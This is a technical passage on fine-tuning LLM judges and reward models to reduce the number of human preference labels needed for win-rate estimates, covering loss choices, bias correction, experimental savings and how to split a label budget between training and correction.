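One advantage of starting from a reward model is that it scores each response separately, so swapping the responses changes ẑ to exactly 1 − ẑ. A language model that reads both responses together can compare them in detail, but it often favours the response in one position.

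Position bias lowers ρ if the order of the responses is random. In the example with four kinds of item, adding 0.1 to the label of whichever response comes first would reduce ρ² from 0.34 to 0.30. A constant shift would cancel if the first model's response always came first, but real position bias varies between items. Averaging the judge's output over both orders removes the problem but doubles the computation. Zhu, Wang and Wang instead addressed the bias during training, by adding a copy of each example with the responses and their scores swapped.

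The number of human labels a judge saves before fine-tuning is a poor guide to the number it saves afterwards. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models, and the one that initially saved fewer labels on Chatbot Arena saved more after fine-tuning. It is therefore better to fine-tune two or three candidates and compare them, if the budget allows.

### What each loss rewards

Three training objectives are relevant here. For one human label z and one judge output ẑ they are:

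- log-likelihood, to be maximized: z log ẑ + (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ)
- squared error, to be minimized: (z − ẑ)²
- the Bradley–Terry probability of the chosen response, to be maximized: zẑ + (1 − z)(1 − ẑ)

Log-likelihood is the standard choice for reward models. The Bradley–Terry probability without the logarithm is the objective that Zhou and colleagues state. The difference shows on an item where 60% of people prefer the first response:

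| Judge's output | Expected log-likelihood | Expected squared error | Expected probability of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.67 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | −0.98 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | −1.85 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

When 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, log-likelihood and squared error are both best if the judge outputs 0.60, the expected label. The expected probability of the chosen response, however, keeps rising as the output approaches 1. If q is the share of people who prefer the first response and ẑ is the judge's output, this expected probability is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)ẑ, which is in effect the judge's expected agreement with people. Because it is linear in ẑ, maximizing it pushes the output to 1 or 0 unless people are evenly split.

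This may matter little in a short training run. When ẑ is near 0.5, all three objectives push the reward gap in the same direction, with strengths in a fixed proportion. They diverge as ẑ moves toward 0 or 1. The saving rose substantially in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, so their training didn't destroy the graded information. Still, log-likelihood is just as easy to compute and has the right optimum.

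Squared error has a direct link to the saving. With λ at its best value, its average over a model pair splits into three parts:

average of (z − ẑ)² = (1 − ρ²) Var(z) + (1 − λ)² Var(ẑ) + (p − μ)²

Only (1 − ρ²) Var(z) affects the control-variate estimate. The other two terms penalize a wrong scale and a wrong average, which the estimate corrects. A judge that outputs m minimizes the whole sum, so squared error is a sound training target. The residual variance, which is the sum without its last term, can also serve as a training loss. Squared error can be misleading for comparing finished judges, however, because a judge with the higher ρ may also have the higher squared error if its average is far off.

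### Training on the distribution of preferences

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to write down the probability that people would prefer one response over another. They used two methods, depending on the available labels.

When items had several labels each, they averaged the labels and used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to write that average. When each item had only one label, z, they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a probability ẑ and received a reward of 1 − (z − ẑ)², or 0 if a program found no valid number in its output. A second version used log-likelihood as the reward and kept ẑ between 0.001 and 0.999 so that one confident mistake couldn't dominate training.

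One label per item is enough because the expected squared error on an item is (ẑ − q)² + q(1 − q). The noise term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the output ẑ, so the best output is still ẑ = q, even though no one observes q. Li and colleagues prove that both rewards have this optimum, apart from the limits at 0.001 and 0.999.

They gave each method 50,000 labels, with ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts for the averages and one label on each of 50,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The test used 1,000 other prompts with ten labels each. The table shows squared error against the average of those ten labels and agreement with the majority of those labels.

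| Method | Gemma 2 9B: squared error | Agreement | Qwen 2.5 7B: squared error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, no training | 0.116 | 81% | 0.178 | 74% |
| The same, rescaled | 0.084 | 81% | 0.117 | 74% |
| Fine-tuning on averages | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning, squared error | 0.076 | 87% | 0.089 | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning, log-likelihood | 0.093 | 85% | 0.119 | 82% |

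Reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward did best on both models. Li and colleagues think the log-likelihood reward did worse because its heavy penalties make training unstable. This may not apply to reward models, which learn from the log-likelihood without reinforcement learning.

The two methods differ in the number of prompts as well as the training technique. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. It did better than with no training but worse than when trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each, so the variety of prompts mattered.

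For the rescaled row, the model's internal scores were divided by one constant, fitted on separate data, before being turned into probabilities. This leaves the judge's choices unchanged, but on Gemma it brought the squared error below that of fine-tuning on averages. Anyone who fine-tunes a judge should compare the result with rescaling, which takes little compute.

This evidence is only indirect for saving human labels, because the training and test labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. It played various personas, such as a safety advocate or an everyday user, and its votes may be easier to predict than real people's. On 1,000 comparisons labelled by three human experts, the Gemma judge that did best on the main test agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues don't report correlations within model pairs. They did use human votes to estimate the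 win rate between two versions of Gemma, and the closest fine-tuned judge was off by 7 percentage points, an error that a control variate would remove.

### Reward models that overrate particular language models

Some reward models favour the responses of particular language models more than people do. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example involving Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model tuned on preference data. Its Chatbot Arena rating implies a win rate of about 42% against GPT-4o mini, but the rewards from Skywork-8B, one of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned, imply about 79%.

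CHARM corrects this in three steps:

1. Both language models respond to 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scores the responses.
2. A program finds the constant Δ that, when added to every reward of the overrated model, makes the average preference probability equal to the win rate implied by the Arena ratings.
3. The corrected rewards decide which response in each pair counts as preferred, and the reward model is fine-tuned on these pairs.

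The method requires no new human labels. Zhu, Tan and colleagues divide the mismatch between the two win rates by the larger of the two models' expected win rates. The method reduced this ratio from 0.64 to 0.03. On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response, Skywork-8B improved from 69.9% to 71.5%.

Overrating of this size makes the judge's average too inaccurate to use as the final estimate. A control variate is much less sensitive, because every comparison within a model pair involves the same overrated model, so much of the overrating cancels. Some remains because the overrating applies to the rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula is nonlinear, so the same change in reward changes some preference probabilities more than others.

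Suppose the correct reward gaps in a pair are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, equally often, and the judge adds 2 to each. Its average label rises from 0.50 to 0.83, an error of 33 percentage points, but the judge keeps 92% of its saving in human labels. It loses the other 8% because its outputs are squeezed together near 1. Using the reward gap r₁ − r₂ as the control variate avoids this because the added 2 cancels exactly, and the judge then keeps 99.8% of the saving in this example. The estimate doesn't require the judge's output to lie between 0 and 1. But if some reward gaps are very large, they can dominate the correlation, so it is worth computing ρ² with both the label and the gap.

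Overrating that varies from item to item is more harmful. Zhu, Tan and colleagues measured the mismatch by type of prompt and found 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning but 0.89 for factual questions. They also found that the uncorrected reward model's preferred responses contained emojis 2.4 times as often as its rejected ones. If only some of a model's responses contain emojis, the judge's bias toward them adds noise within the pair and lowers ρ. A single constant can't remove that noise, although the fine-tuning that follows may reduce it.

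When Zhu, Tan and colleagues instead fine-tuned Skywork-8B on about 55,000 actual Arena votes, the mismatch only fell to 0.46, and the RM-Bench score dropped to 60.4%. Yet Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same reward model on the same kind of data and roughly tripled its saving in human labels. These findings are compatible because the remaining overrating largely cancels in a control variate, and RM-Bench tests accuracy on subtle errors and safety rather than how well a judge predicts Arena users' votes. A drop on a general benchmark is therefore no reason to reject a judge used only to save human labels.

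### Choosing a checkpoint by its correlation within pairs

Training data usually combine many model pairs, and a judge can improve on such data just by recognizing which model is generally better. Suppose the first model wins 80% of the comparisons in one pair and 20% in another, with equally many items in each pair and no ties. Judge A recognizes the stronger model from its style and outputs 0.8 for every item in the first pair and 0.2 for every item in the second. Judge B can't identify the stronger model, but it picks the response people prefer 70% of the time, whether that response came from the first or second model.

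| | Agreement | ρ² over both pairs together | ρ² within each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 0.36 | 0 |
| Judge B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Judge A does better than Judge B on both pooled measures but saves no labels, while Judge B saves 11%. The training target is sound, because an ideal judge, which outputs m, would be best on every measure. But an imperfect judge may learn the easy differences between models first, and this improves its results on pooled measures even if it saves no labels.

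Zhou and colleagues chose their learning rate and batch size by accuracy on comparisons involving one held-out model. Holding out a model is the right idea, since the judge will later face models it hasn't seen, but accuracy is the wrong measure. A better procedure is:

1. Before training, set aside every comparison that involves one language model.
2. Save the judge at regular intervals during training.
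3. For each saved version, compute ρ² separately for each pair formed by the held-out model and an opponent, counting ties as 0.5.
4. Average these values over the pairs and keep the version with the highest average.

A single pair gives too noisy an estimate of ρ². With 100 labels and a true correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.075, which is as large as many of the differences that matter. Averaging over 19 opponents reduces the standard error to about 0.017. Comparisons between versions are somewhat more precise, because all versions label the same items.

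The same check determines how long to train. Zhou and colleagues made one pass through their data, as did Zhu, Tan and colleagues. Li and colleagues made three passes when fine-tuning on averages and one in reinforcement learning. On repeated passes, the judge can start to memorize individual votes, including variation due to who happened to vote. Log-likelihood on the training data then keeps improving as the outputs move towards 0 and 1, while ρ² on the held-out model levels off or falls.

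## How much fine-tuning raised the saving in experiments

In the most direct test, Zhou and colleagues measured the saving before and after fine-tuning on two collections of human labels that Zheng and colleagues described in 2023. Chatbot Arena supplied about 33,000 labels on 20 language models, from website visitors who wrote their own prompts. MT-Bench supplied about 3,360 labels on six models that all answered the same 80 questions. Zhou and colleagues computed ρ² only for model pairs with at least 100 labels, which left 121 of the 190 pairs on Chatbot Arena and 14 of the 15 on MT-Bench.

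The experiments used four judges. GPT-4 was prompted, and the other three were reward models: GRM-2B, with 2 billion parameters, and ArmoRM-8B and Skywork-8B, with 8 billion each. GRM-2B and Skywork-8B were fine-tuned, while ArmoRM-8B and GPT-4 were used only off the shelf.

The experiment imitates the arrival of a new language model:

1. Pick one language model and remove every comparison that involves it.
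2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the judge on the remaining comparisons, leaving out ties.
3. Have this copy label the removed comparisons, and compute ρ² for each pair formed by the held-out model and an opponent.
4. Repeat this for every language model in the collection, and average ρ² over the pairs.

Each reward model therefore needed 20 training runs on Chatbot Arena and six on MT-Bench. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 32 comparisons. The learning rate was 1e-6 for GRM-2B on Chatbot Arena and 3e-6 in the other three cases. Fine-tuning took four H100 GPUs for Skywork-8B and one for GRM-2B.

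### Savings before and after

| Judge | Chatbot Arena: saving | Approximate ρ | MT-Bench: saving | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 0.33 | 5.7% | 0.24 |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 0.41 | 10.9% | 0.33 |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 0.29 | 7.5% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 0.50 | 12.6% | 0.35 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 0.35 | 9.6% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 0.35 | 11.9% | 0.34 |

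The values of ρ are square roots of the average savings, so they slightly exceed the average correlation if the pairs differ.

Fine-tuning raised the saving in all four cases, by between 5.1 and 16.5 percentage points. Skywork-8B's saving on Chatbot Arena tripled, but the number of human labels needed to match 1,000 human-only labels fell by only 18%, from 917 with the untuned judge to 752 with the fine-tuned one. In the other three cases, that number fell by 6% or 7%.

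On Chatbot Arena, both fine-tuned reward models saved more labels than GPT-4, and Skywork-8B saved twice as many. On MT-Bench, Skywork-8B's saving was only 0.7 points higher than GPT-4's, and GRM-2B's was lower than GPT-4's. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because it gave hard verdicts, while the reward models gave graded ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested the ρ² rule by resampling, running the evaluation 1,000 times for each combination of model pair and number of human labels. The rule held for Skywork-8B both before and after fine-tuning, but this test can't confirm the values of ρ², because the simulated error comes from the same labels as the correlation. If the labels on some pair happened to show too high a correlation, the simulated error on that pair would be too low by the same proportion.

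The fine-tuned judge could not have replaced the human labels. When Zhou and colleagues averaged its labels over all the items of a pair, the error was far larger than that of the control-variate estimate, and the same was true of GPT-4. A likely reason is that the training data contained no labels on the held-out model, so the judge could learn what people like in a response but not whether it was overrating that particular model.

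### Sampling error in the savings

A squared correlation computed from a small sample is slightly too high on average. If the true correlation is zero and the data are normally distributed, the expected value of ρ² from k labels is 1/(k − 1), or about 1 percentage point at 100 labels. For other correlations the excess is roughly

(1 − ρ²)(1 − 2ρ²) / k

At 100 labels, this is 0.8 points for the untuned Skywork-8B on Chatbot Arena and 0.4 points for the fine-tuned version. Correcting for it would lower both savings but slightly increase the difference between them.

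For a single pair, the standard error of a 25% saving is about 7.5 points at 100 labels. Averaging over 121 pairs reduces it to about 0.7 points if the pairs are independent, so the gain of 16.5 points is far too large to be due to chance.

MT-Bench has only 14 usable pairs, with an average of roughly 235 labels each, so an average saving has a standard error of about 1 point. The true standard error is probably higher, because several people often labelled the same item and the same responses recur in many pairs. The lead of 0.7 points over GPT-4 is less than one standard error. Fine-tuning gained just over 5 points for both reward models, which is more credible, especially since the judge labelled the same items before and after training.

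### How far the result reaches

Zhou and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs that matched a held-out model with a model whose responses the judge had seen in training. This covers a developer who compares a new model with an established one, but not a developer who compares two versions of an unreleased model.

Being familiar with the opponent may not help the judge much on Chatbot Arena, because recognizing a weak model saves no labels when every comparison is between the same two models. The judge could still learn to recognize the opponent's typical failures, such as needless refusals, which might help because they vary from item to item.

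On MT-Bench, the training and test data overlap much more closely. Each model answered each question once, so the training data contained the same opponent responses used in the test, with human labels comparing them to other models' responses. If an opponent's answer lost to most rivals, it probably loses to the held-out model too, and a judge that has memorized this will have a higher correlation with the human labels. The MT-Bench savings are the smaller of the two sets, but they may still overstate what fine-tuning would save on new questions.

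The choice of training settings is a smaller concern. For Skywork-8B on Chatbot Arena, Zhou and colleagues tried six learning rates and three batch sizes, and kept the combination with the highest accuracy on comparisons involving RWKV-4-Raven-14B, the first model in alphabetical order. They chose the settings for the other cases in a similar way. The comparisons used for this choice also count toward the reported average, which could inflate it. But they make up only about a tenth of all pairs, and picking the best of 18 combinations on a few thousand labels is unlikely to raise accuracy much by chance.

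Choosing the learning rate by accuracy instead of by ρ² within pairs may have reduced the saving. *REAL* (2026), a method for training judges with reinforcement learning, uses squared error because a correlation describes a whole set of items and can't serve as the reward for a single one. A correlation can still be used to compare learning rates, because the judge trained at each rate has already labelled a whole set of items.

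Averages also don't show how much the saving varies between pairs, which Zhou and colleagues plot in an appendix. An average saving of 25% could mean that every pair saves about 25%, or that half the pairs save 10% and half save 40%. Someone who evaluates a single pair and plans for 750 labels instead of 1,000 would have too few if that pair saves only 10%, because it would need 900. The plots probably exaggerate the variation between pairs, because the 7.5-point sampling error adds to the true differences.

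The results are also old for the field, since the language models compared date from 2023 or earlier and the judges from 2024 or earlier. Newer models write better responses, and the differences between them may be harder for a judge to detect. The savings also assume that the pool is much larger than the number of human labels, and are smaller when it isn't.

### Why Chatbot Arena gained more

Skywork-8B accounts for nearly all of the difference in gains between the two collections. Fine-tuning raised its saving by 16.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 5.1 on MT-Bench, and raised GRM-2B's by 6.5 and 5.2 points.

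The amount of training data is the most likely cause. Removing one of 20 models leaves about 90% of the Chatbot Arena labels, or roughly 30,000. Removing one of six leaves two thirds of the MT-Bench labels, or about 2,200. With one pass over the data and 32 comparisons per batch, a judge received at most about 930 updates on Chatbot Arena and 70 on MT-Bench, and fewer once ties were dropped. The few updates on MT-Bench could not move either judge far from its starting point, which fits their nearly identical gains there.

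On Chatbot Arena, GRM-2B gained far less from fine-tuning than Skywork-8B did with the same amount of data. GRM-2B has a quarter of the parameters and was trained at a third of the learning rate, and either difference could have limited its gain.

More varied prompts probably also helped, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiment. Chatbot Arena's visitors asked whatever they liked, while the MT-Bench labels cover only 80 questions.

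Another possible cause is that the untuned reward models did not share the tastes of Chatbot Arena's visitors. Zhou and colleagues also measured how many GPT-4 labels each reward model would save if GPT-4's verdicts were the target instead of human ones:

| Untuned judge | Arena: human labels saved | Arena: GPT-4 labels saved | MT-Bench: human labels saved | MT-Bench: GPT-4 labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
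| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 22.8% | 5.7% | 14.6% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 13.5% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 16.0% | 9.6% | 18.8% |

All three reward models predicted GPT-4 better than they predicted people. This is partly because people disagree with each other, but the reward models may also share some of GPT-4's preferences. Fine-tuning on enough votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors can replace those preferences with the visitors' own, and the fine-tuned Skywork-8B did predict the visitors' votes much better than GPT-4 did. But the reward models predicted GPT-4 better than people on MT-Bench too, so this mismatch can explain the difference between the two collections only together with the difference in training data.

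The saving can depend heavily on who supplies the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares one set of judge scores on 1,600 machine-written summaries with ratings from two human panels. The scores correlated at 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. If those correlations held within a model pair, the same judge would save 30% of the experts' labels and almost none of the crowdworkers'. The experts had discussed their disagreements before settling on a rating and the crowdworkers had not, so the gap between the correlations does not measure a difference in skill.

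Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 saved about 12% of the human labels on both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and Skywork-8B saved about 8% on both. These similar savings give little sign that one collection's raters were easier to predict, although MT-Bench's were mostly graduate students and Chatbot Arena's were anonymous visitors. Human disagreement was not the limiting factor on MT-Bench either. The agreement between its raters puts the ceiling on the saving above 60% for the whole collection, and even a much lower ceiling on close pairs would still be above 12.6%.

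Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, give another reason to doubt that MT-Bench labels are harder to learn. They left 50 judges unchanged and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from each judge's internal activations. On MT-Bench, the judges' own verdicts, averaged over both response orders, had a mean accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 75.6% for the best type of probe. On Chatbot Arena the gain was smaller, from 61.6% to 63.1%. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but the two results don't contradict each other, since a probe can raise its pooled accuracy just by recognizing strong models.

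A direct test would be to fine-tune Skywork-8B on 2,200 random Chatbot Arena votes. If its saving then rose by about 5 points, the amount of data would explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues report results only for judges trained on all the available votes.

### Other before-and-after measurements

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report how well a judge matched human judgments before and after adaptation to human labels, but most use measures that can't be converted into a saving in labels. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) adapted judges to ratings of a shopping chatbot. *LitReview Arena*, a platform where researchers vote between literature reviews, adapted a judge by putting human-labelled examples in its prompt. The table shows their results alongside one from Mukherjee and Sitaram and the two for Skywork-8B.

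| Study and judge | Human-labelled items | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: Skywork-8B, Chatbot Arena | About 30,000 | ρ² within pairs | 8.3% | 24.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues: Skywork-8B, MT-Bench | About 2,200 | ρ² within pairs | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram: Mistral-Small-24B | 3,349 | Pooled accuracy | 70.0% | 65.9% |
| Janusko and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity | 9,615 | Pooled agreement (Krippendorff's α) | −0.54 | 0.75 |
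| *LitReview Arena*: Qwen3-235B, overall usefulness | Drawn from 500 comparisons | Pooled accuracy | 60.6% | 79.2% |

Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiment shows that fine-tuning on a few thousand labels can do harm. They trained all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge on labels from several benchmarks and tested it on 590 other items. Most of the damage was on a safety benchmark, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. On the other benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, and training mainly taught the judge to answer in the expected format. They used a standard recipe without tuning its settings, so a better-tuned run might have avoided the loss.

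LoRA, a lighter method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, did much better in another of their comparisons, raising average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%. A probe with the same number of human labels reached 63.4%, about half that gain. These accuracies combine many model pairs, so part of the improvement may come from recognizing the stronger model.

Janusko and colleagues report the largest rise in the table, but it exaggerates what a control variate would gain. They used soft prompt tuning, which keeps the judge's weights fixed and learns 32 vectors to place before the prompt text. Three people had rated each chatbot response from 1 to 5, and the judge learned to predict their rounded average. Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for systematic disagreement.

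Before training, Llama 3.1 8B applied the toxicity scale partly in reverse. Simply reversing its scores raised α from −0.54 to 0.39, and giving it the raters' full guidelines raised α to 0.64. Since λ can be negative, much of the improvement in α would have saved no human labels.

The untuned Qwen models in the same study had a more serious problem. Most of their bias and toxicity scores were 1 or 2, and scores that barely vary carry little information. Soft prompt tuning raised agreement in all 12 combinations of model and rating task. So some of these gains probably reflect a higher correlation as well as corrections to the scale, but the study doesn't separate the two.

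*LitReview Arena* gave the judge a few earlier comparisons with the experts' votes, chosen for their similarity in topic or structure, along with research gaps that human reviewers had identified. The judge's accuracy on individual comparisons of overall usefulness was 0.792, up 19 points from 0.606 for the untuned judge. The paper gives the starting figure as 0.467, which would make the gain 32 points, but that figure is the rank correlation between two leaderboards. Accuracy on literature coverage fell slightly, from 0.586 to 0.576, although the paper presents it as a modest gain.

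*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that putting examples in the prompt performed poorly compared with a statistical model that corrects a judge's ratings using a small number of human labels. The correction improved accuracy, calibration and the likelihood of the human ratings on every dataset, though better calibration alone saves few labels.

Gao and colleagues measure something closer to the quantity that matters for the saving. They rank automatic metrics for machine translation by the squared correlation within each pair of translation systems, averaged over all pairs, which is the same kind of average that Zhou and colleagues use. These rankings differ substantially from those based on how well a metric orders whole systems. A study that reports only how well a metric orders systems therefore provides little information about the saving.

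The experiments didn't measure any judge both before and after fine-tuning, but a comparison of two translation metrics suggests that training on human ratings increases the saving. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, while MetricX is a neural network trained on human ratings. Combining either metric with human ratings gave narrower confidence intervals than human ratings alone, and MetricX narrowed them much more. The two metrics differ in many other ways, so training on human ratings can't explain the whole difference.

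*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) measures the benefit as a gain in effective sample size, which is the number of human-only labels that would give the same precision. It adapts judges to human ratings of AI responses and then simulates evaluations in which people label about 10% of the items. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true average close to 95% of the time. The 10% excludes the labels used to train the judge and a separate 40% of the test set used for calibration. Zhou and colleagues' savings also exclude the training labels, which were free because Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench had already published them. An evaluator who has to collect new labels must include them in the cost.

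## Dividing new human labels between training and correction

Suppose an evaluator has no old votes to train a judge on and can afford n new human labels. A label used for training is lost to the correction, so s training labels leave k = n − s correction labels. (Cross-fitting lets every label do both jobs, at the price of training several judges.)

### The break-even share

If the evaluator keeps the off-the-shelf judge, all n labels go into the correction. On a very large pool the variance of the estimate is then

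(1 − ρ²before) × Var(z) / n

With a fine-tuned judge, it is

(1 − ρ²after) × Var(z) / (n − s)

Fine-tuning gives the lower variance only if

s/n < (ρ²after − ρ²before) / (1 − ρ²before)

For Skywork-8B on Chatbot Arena, fine-tuning raised the saving in human labels from 8.3% to 24.8%. It is therefore worthwhile only if training uses no more than 0.165 / 0.917 = 18% of the new labels.

The 18% is also the most that fine-tuning could reduce the variance if training took no labels away from correction. If training uses half of that share, 9% of the labels, the variance falls by 10%.

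Zhou and colleagues' judges needed thousands of training labels for their gains. Dividing the number of training labels by the break-even share gives the smallest budget at which fine-tuning would have paid off:

| Judge and collection | Training labels | Saving before and after | Break-even share | Break-even budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B, Chatbot Arena | About 30,000 | 8.3%, 24.8% | 18% | 170,000 |
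| GRM-2B, Chatbot Arena | About 30,000 | 10.6%, 17.1% | 7.3% | 410,000 |
| Skywork-8B, MT-Bench | About 2,200 | 7.5%, 12.6% | 5.5% | 40,000 |
| GRM-2B, MT-Bench | About 2,200 | 5.7%, 10.9% | 5.5% | 40,000 |

Evaluations rarely, if ever, collect 40,000 labels to estimate one win rate. But these break-even budgets may be too high, because all the training labels came from other model pairs. Labels on the target pair might improve the judge with fewer examples. If 500 of them raised the saving from 8.3% to 24.8%, the break-even budget would be about 2,800 labels.

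The budget also covers every evaluation that uses the trained judge. Twenty new model pairs with 1,000 labels each give a total budget of 20,000 labels, which could support up to 3,600 training labels if the judge improved equally on every pair.

A small pool slightly lowers the break-even share, because having fewer items hurts a better judge more. With 1,000 labels and a pool of 10,000 items, the share for Skywork-8B falls from 18% to 16.5%.

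### The best split

How many labels to spend on training depends on how quickly the judge improves. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, assume that the residual variance follows a power law in the number of training labels:

Var(z − ẑ) = A × s^(−β) + F

Here A is the size of the part that training can reduce, β is the speed at which it shrinks, and F is the floor that would remain after unlimited training. Human disagreement is part of that floor. They fix λ at 1, so on a large pool the variance of the estimate is the residual variance divided by the number of correction labels:

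(A × s^(−β) + F) / (n − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the equation for the best split:

βAn × s^(−β−1) − (β + 1)A × s^(−β) − F = 0

The left side falls steadily as s grows, so there is exactly one solution between 0 and n, and a computer finds it by repeatedly halving the interval. For working by hand, this form is easier:

βn = (β + 1)s + (F/A) × s^(β+1)

If the floor F is zero, the best training share is β/(β + 1) at every budget. A higher floor lowers the share because training helps less, and a larger A raises it. When there is a floor, the best number of training labels grows with the budget, but their share of the budget shrinks towards zero. This is because a judge close to its floor hardly improves with more training, while doubling the correction labels still halves the variance.

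Ye and colleagues fitted the power law to a task in which a model predicts a wine critic's rating from the text of the review. They found A = 11.06, β = 0.318 and F = 2.17. For 10,000 labels, the equation becomes

3,180 = 1.318s + 0.196 × s^1.318

and its solution is about 1,030 training labels, or 10.3% of the budget. Without a floor, the share would be 24%.

Missing the best split by a moderate amount widens the confidence interval only slightly. With these constants, using 5% or 20% of the 10,000 labels for training would widen it by about 2%, while using half of them would widen it by 24%.

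Rough estimates of the constants are therefore good enough. When Ye and colleagues refitted the power law on resampled data, A ranged from 10 to 64, but the best share at 10,000 labels stayed between 9.4% and 10.7%. They also tried fitting it with only one training run at each of four sizes, from 250 to 1,000 labels. For a budget of 1,000 labels, the recommended share varied from 10% to 28%. Across all budgets, the predicted interval was at most 10.4% wider than the best possible one, and usually much less.

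The power law goes to infinity as s approaches zero, so it can't describe an off-the-shelf judge. The best split from the equation may therefore be worse than no training, and the evaluator has to check this separately with the break-even rule.

Comparing the estimate with the plain average of n human labels is simpler. Ye and colleagues define R² as 1 − Var(z − ẑ)/Var(z) and show that, on a large pool, the corrected estimate has the lower variance exactly when R² is greater than s/n. This is the break-even rule with a judge that saves nothing before training. Under the power law, at least one split beats the plain average if and only if

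F/Var(z) < 1 − (1 + 1/β) × (βA × n^(−β) / Var(z))^(1/(β+1))

The right side approaches 1 as n grows, so a large enough budget makes training worthwhile by this standard whenever the floor is below the variance of the labels. An evaluator with rough values for the constants can use the condition to rule out training in advance.

### Half the labels saved on wine ratings

The wine experiment used 90,610 reviews from *Wine Enthusiast* magazine, with ratings from 80 to 100. Ye and colleagues set aside 10,000 reviews to fit the power law and treated the average rating of the rest, 88.49, as the true average. An embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, turned each review into a list of numbers, and a small two-layer network predicted the rating from that list. The researchers trained only the two-layer network, which takes much less computation than fine-tuning a whole language model.

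They repeated the evaluation 300 times at each of four budgets, training the network either on residual variance or on squared error:

| Labels | Saving, residual-variance loss | Saving, squared-error loss | Variance reduction from changing the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 8% | 42% |
| 3,000 | 53% | 31% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 54% | 37% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 38% | 22% |

The savings are relative to the plain average of all the labels, so they already account for the labels used in training, but not for the 10,000 reviews used to fit the power law. The results are least stable at 1,000 labels, where the 8% saving had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across repetitions.

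The saving stops growing at 10,000 labels, probably because the pool of unlabelled reviews is too small. With an unlimited pool and a rating variance of about 10, the fitted constants imply a saving of 62%. But the experiment had only about seven unlabelled reviews for each labelled one, and correcting for this with the pool-size formula lowers the predicted saving to about 54%, close to the measured 52%.

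Training on all the labels and skipping the correction was by far the worst option. Its error was 2.2 to 3.2 times that of the plain human average, and most of it was bias.

A comparison with an off-the-shelf model is more relevant to deciding whether to fine-tune. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano rate each wine from its review and used all the human labels for correction. At 1,000 labels, this approach did about as well as the trained network. At the three larger budgets, the trained network had 11% to 22% lower variance. In further tests on clothing reviews and a survey panel, correcting a strong existing predictor was also the better choice at smaller budgets.

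They then tested stronger prompted models and used the training labels only to fit a straight line from the model's rating to the critic's. The allocation rule assigned just 30 to 250 labels to fitting this line. With GPT-5.6 Sol and 10,000 labels, the rule chose the straight line over a more flexible network. A control variate with a tuned λ makes the same adjustment without training labels, so an evaluator who has a strong off-the-shelf judge and tunes λ may not need any.

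### Residual variance or squared error

With λ = 1, residual variance is the right quantity to minimize because the correction removes the judge's average error. A predictor that rates every wine exactly 3 points too low has a squared error of 9 but a residual variance of zero, and a single human rating would correct it. To train on residual variance, Ye and colleagues computed the error r = z − ẑ for each item in a batch, subtracted the batch's average error, and minimized the average square of what remained.

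In theory, the choice of loss often makes no difference. If a predictor can add any constant to its output, squared-error training removes its average error, leaving only the residual variance to minimize. In practice, training stops early and uses small batches, so a predictor may spend much of its training learning to match the average rating, especially when that average is 88 and its initial outputs are far from it.

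A check by Ye and colleagues supports this explanation. When they subtracted the average rating from the training targets, the variance gap between the two losses shrank from 22–42% to 0.5–2.4%. Most of the special loss's advantage therefore came from a problem that this subtraction, which takes one line of code, can fix.

For preference labels, the advantage is likely to be small from the start, because the labels average about 0.5, which is also a reward model's output when its two rewards are equal. If a reward model is trained on pairs in random order, the two losses are identical on average. Swapping the responses turns z into 1 − z and ẑ into 1 − ẑ, which reverses the sign of the error, so the average error is zero. Residual variance is a different loss only if the same model always comes first and the average error is subtracted separately for each model pair. The loss then doesn't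 penalize the judge for overrating one model by a constant amount.

Tuning λ weakens the case for the special loss further, because it also corrects errors of scale, which residual variance still penalizes.

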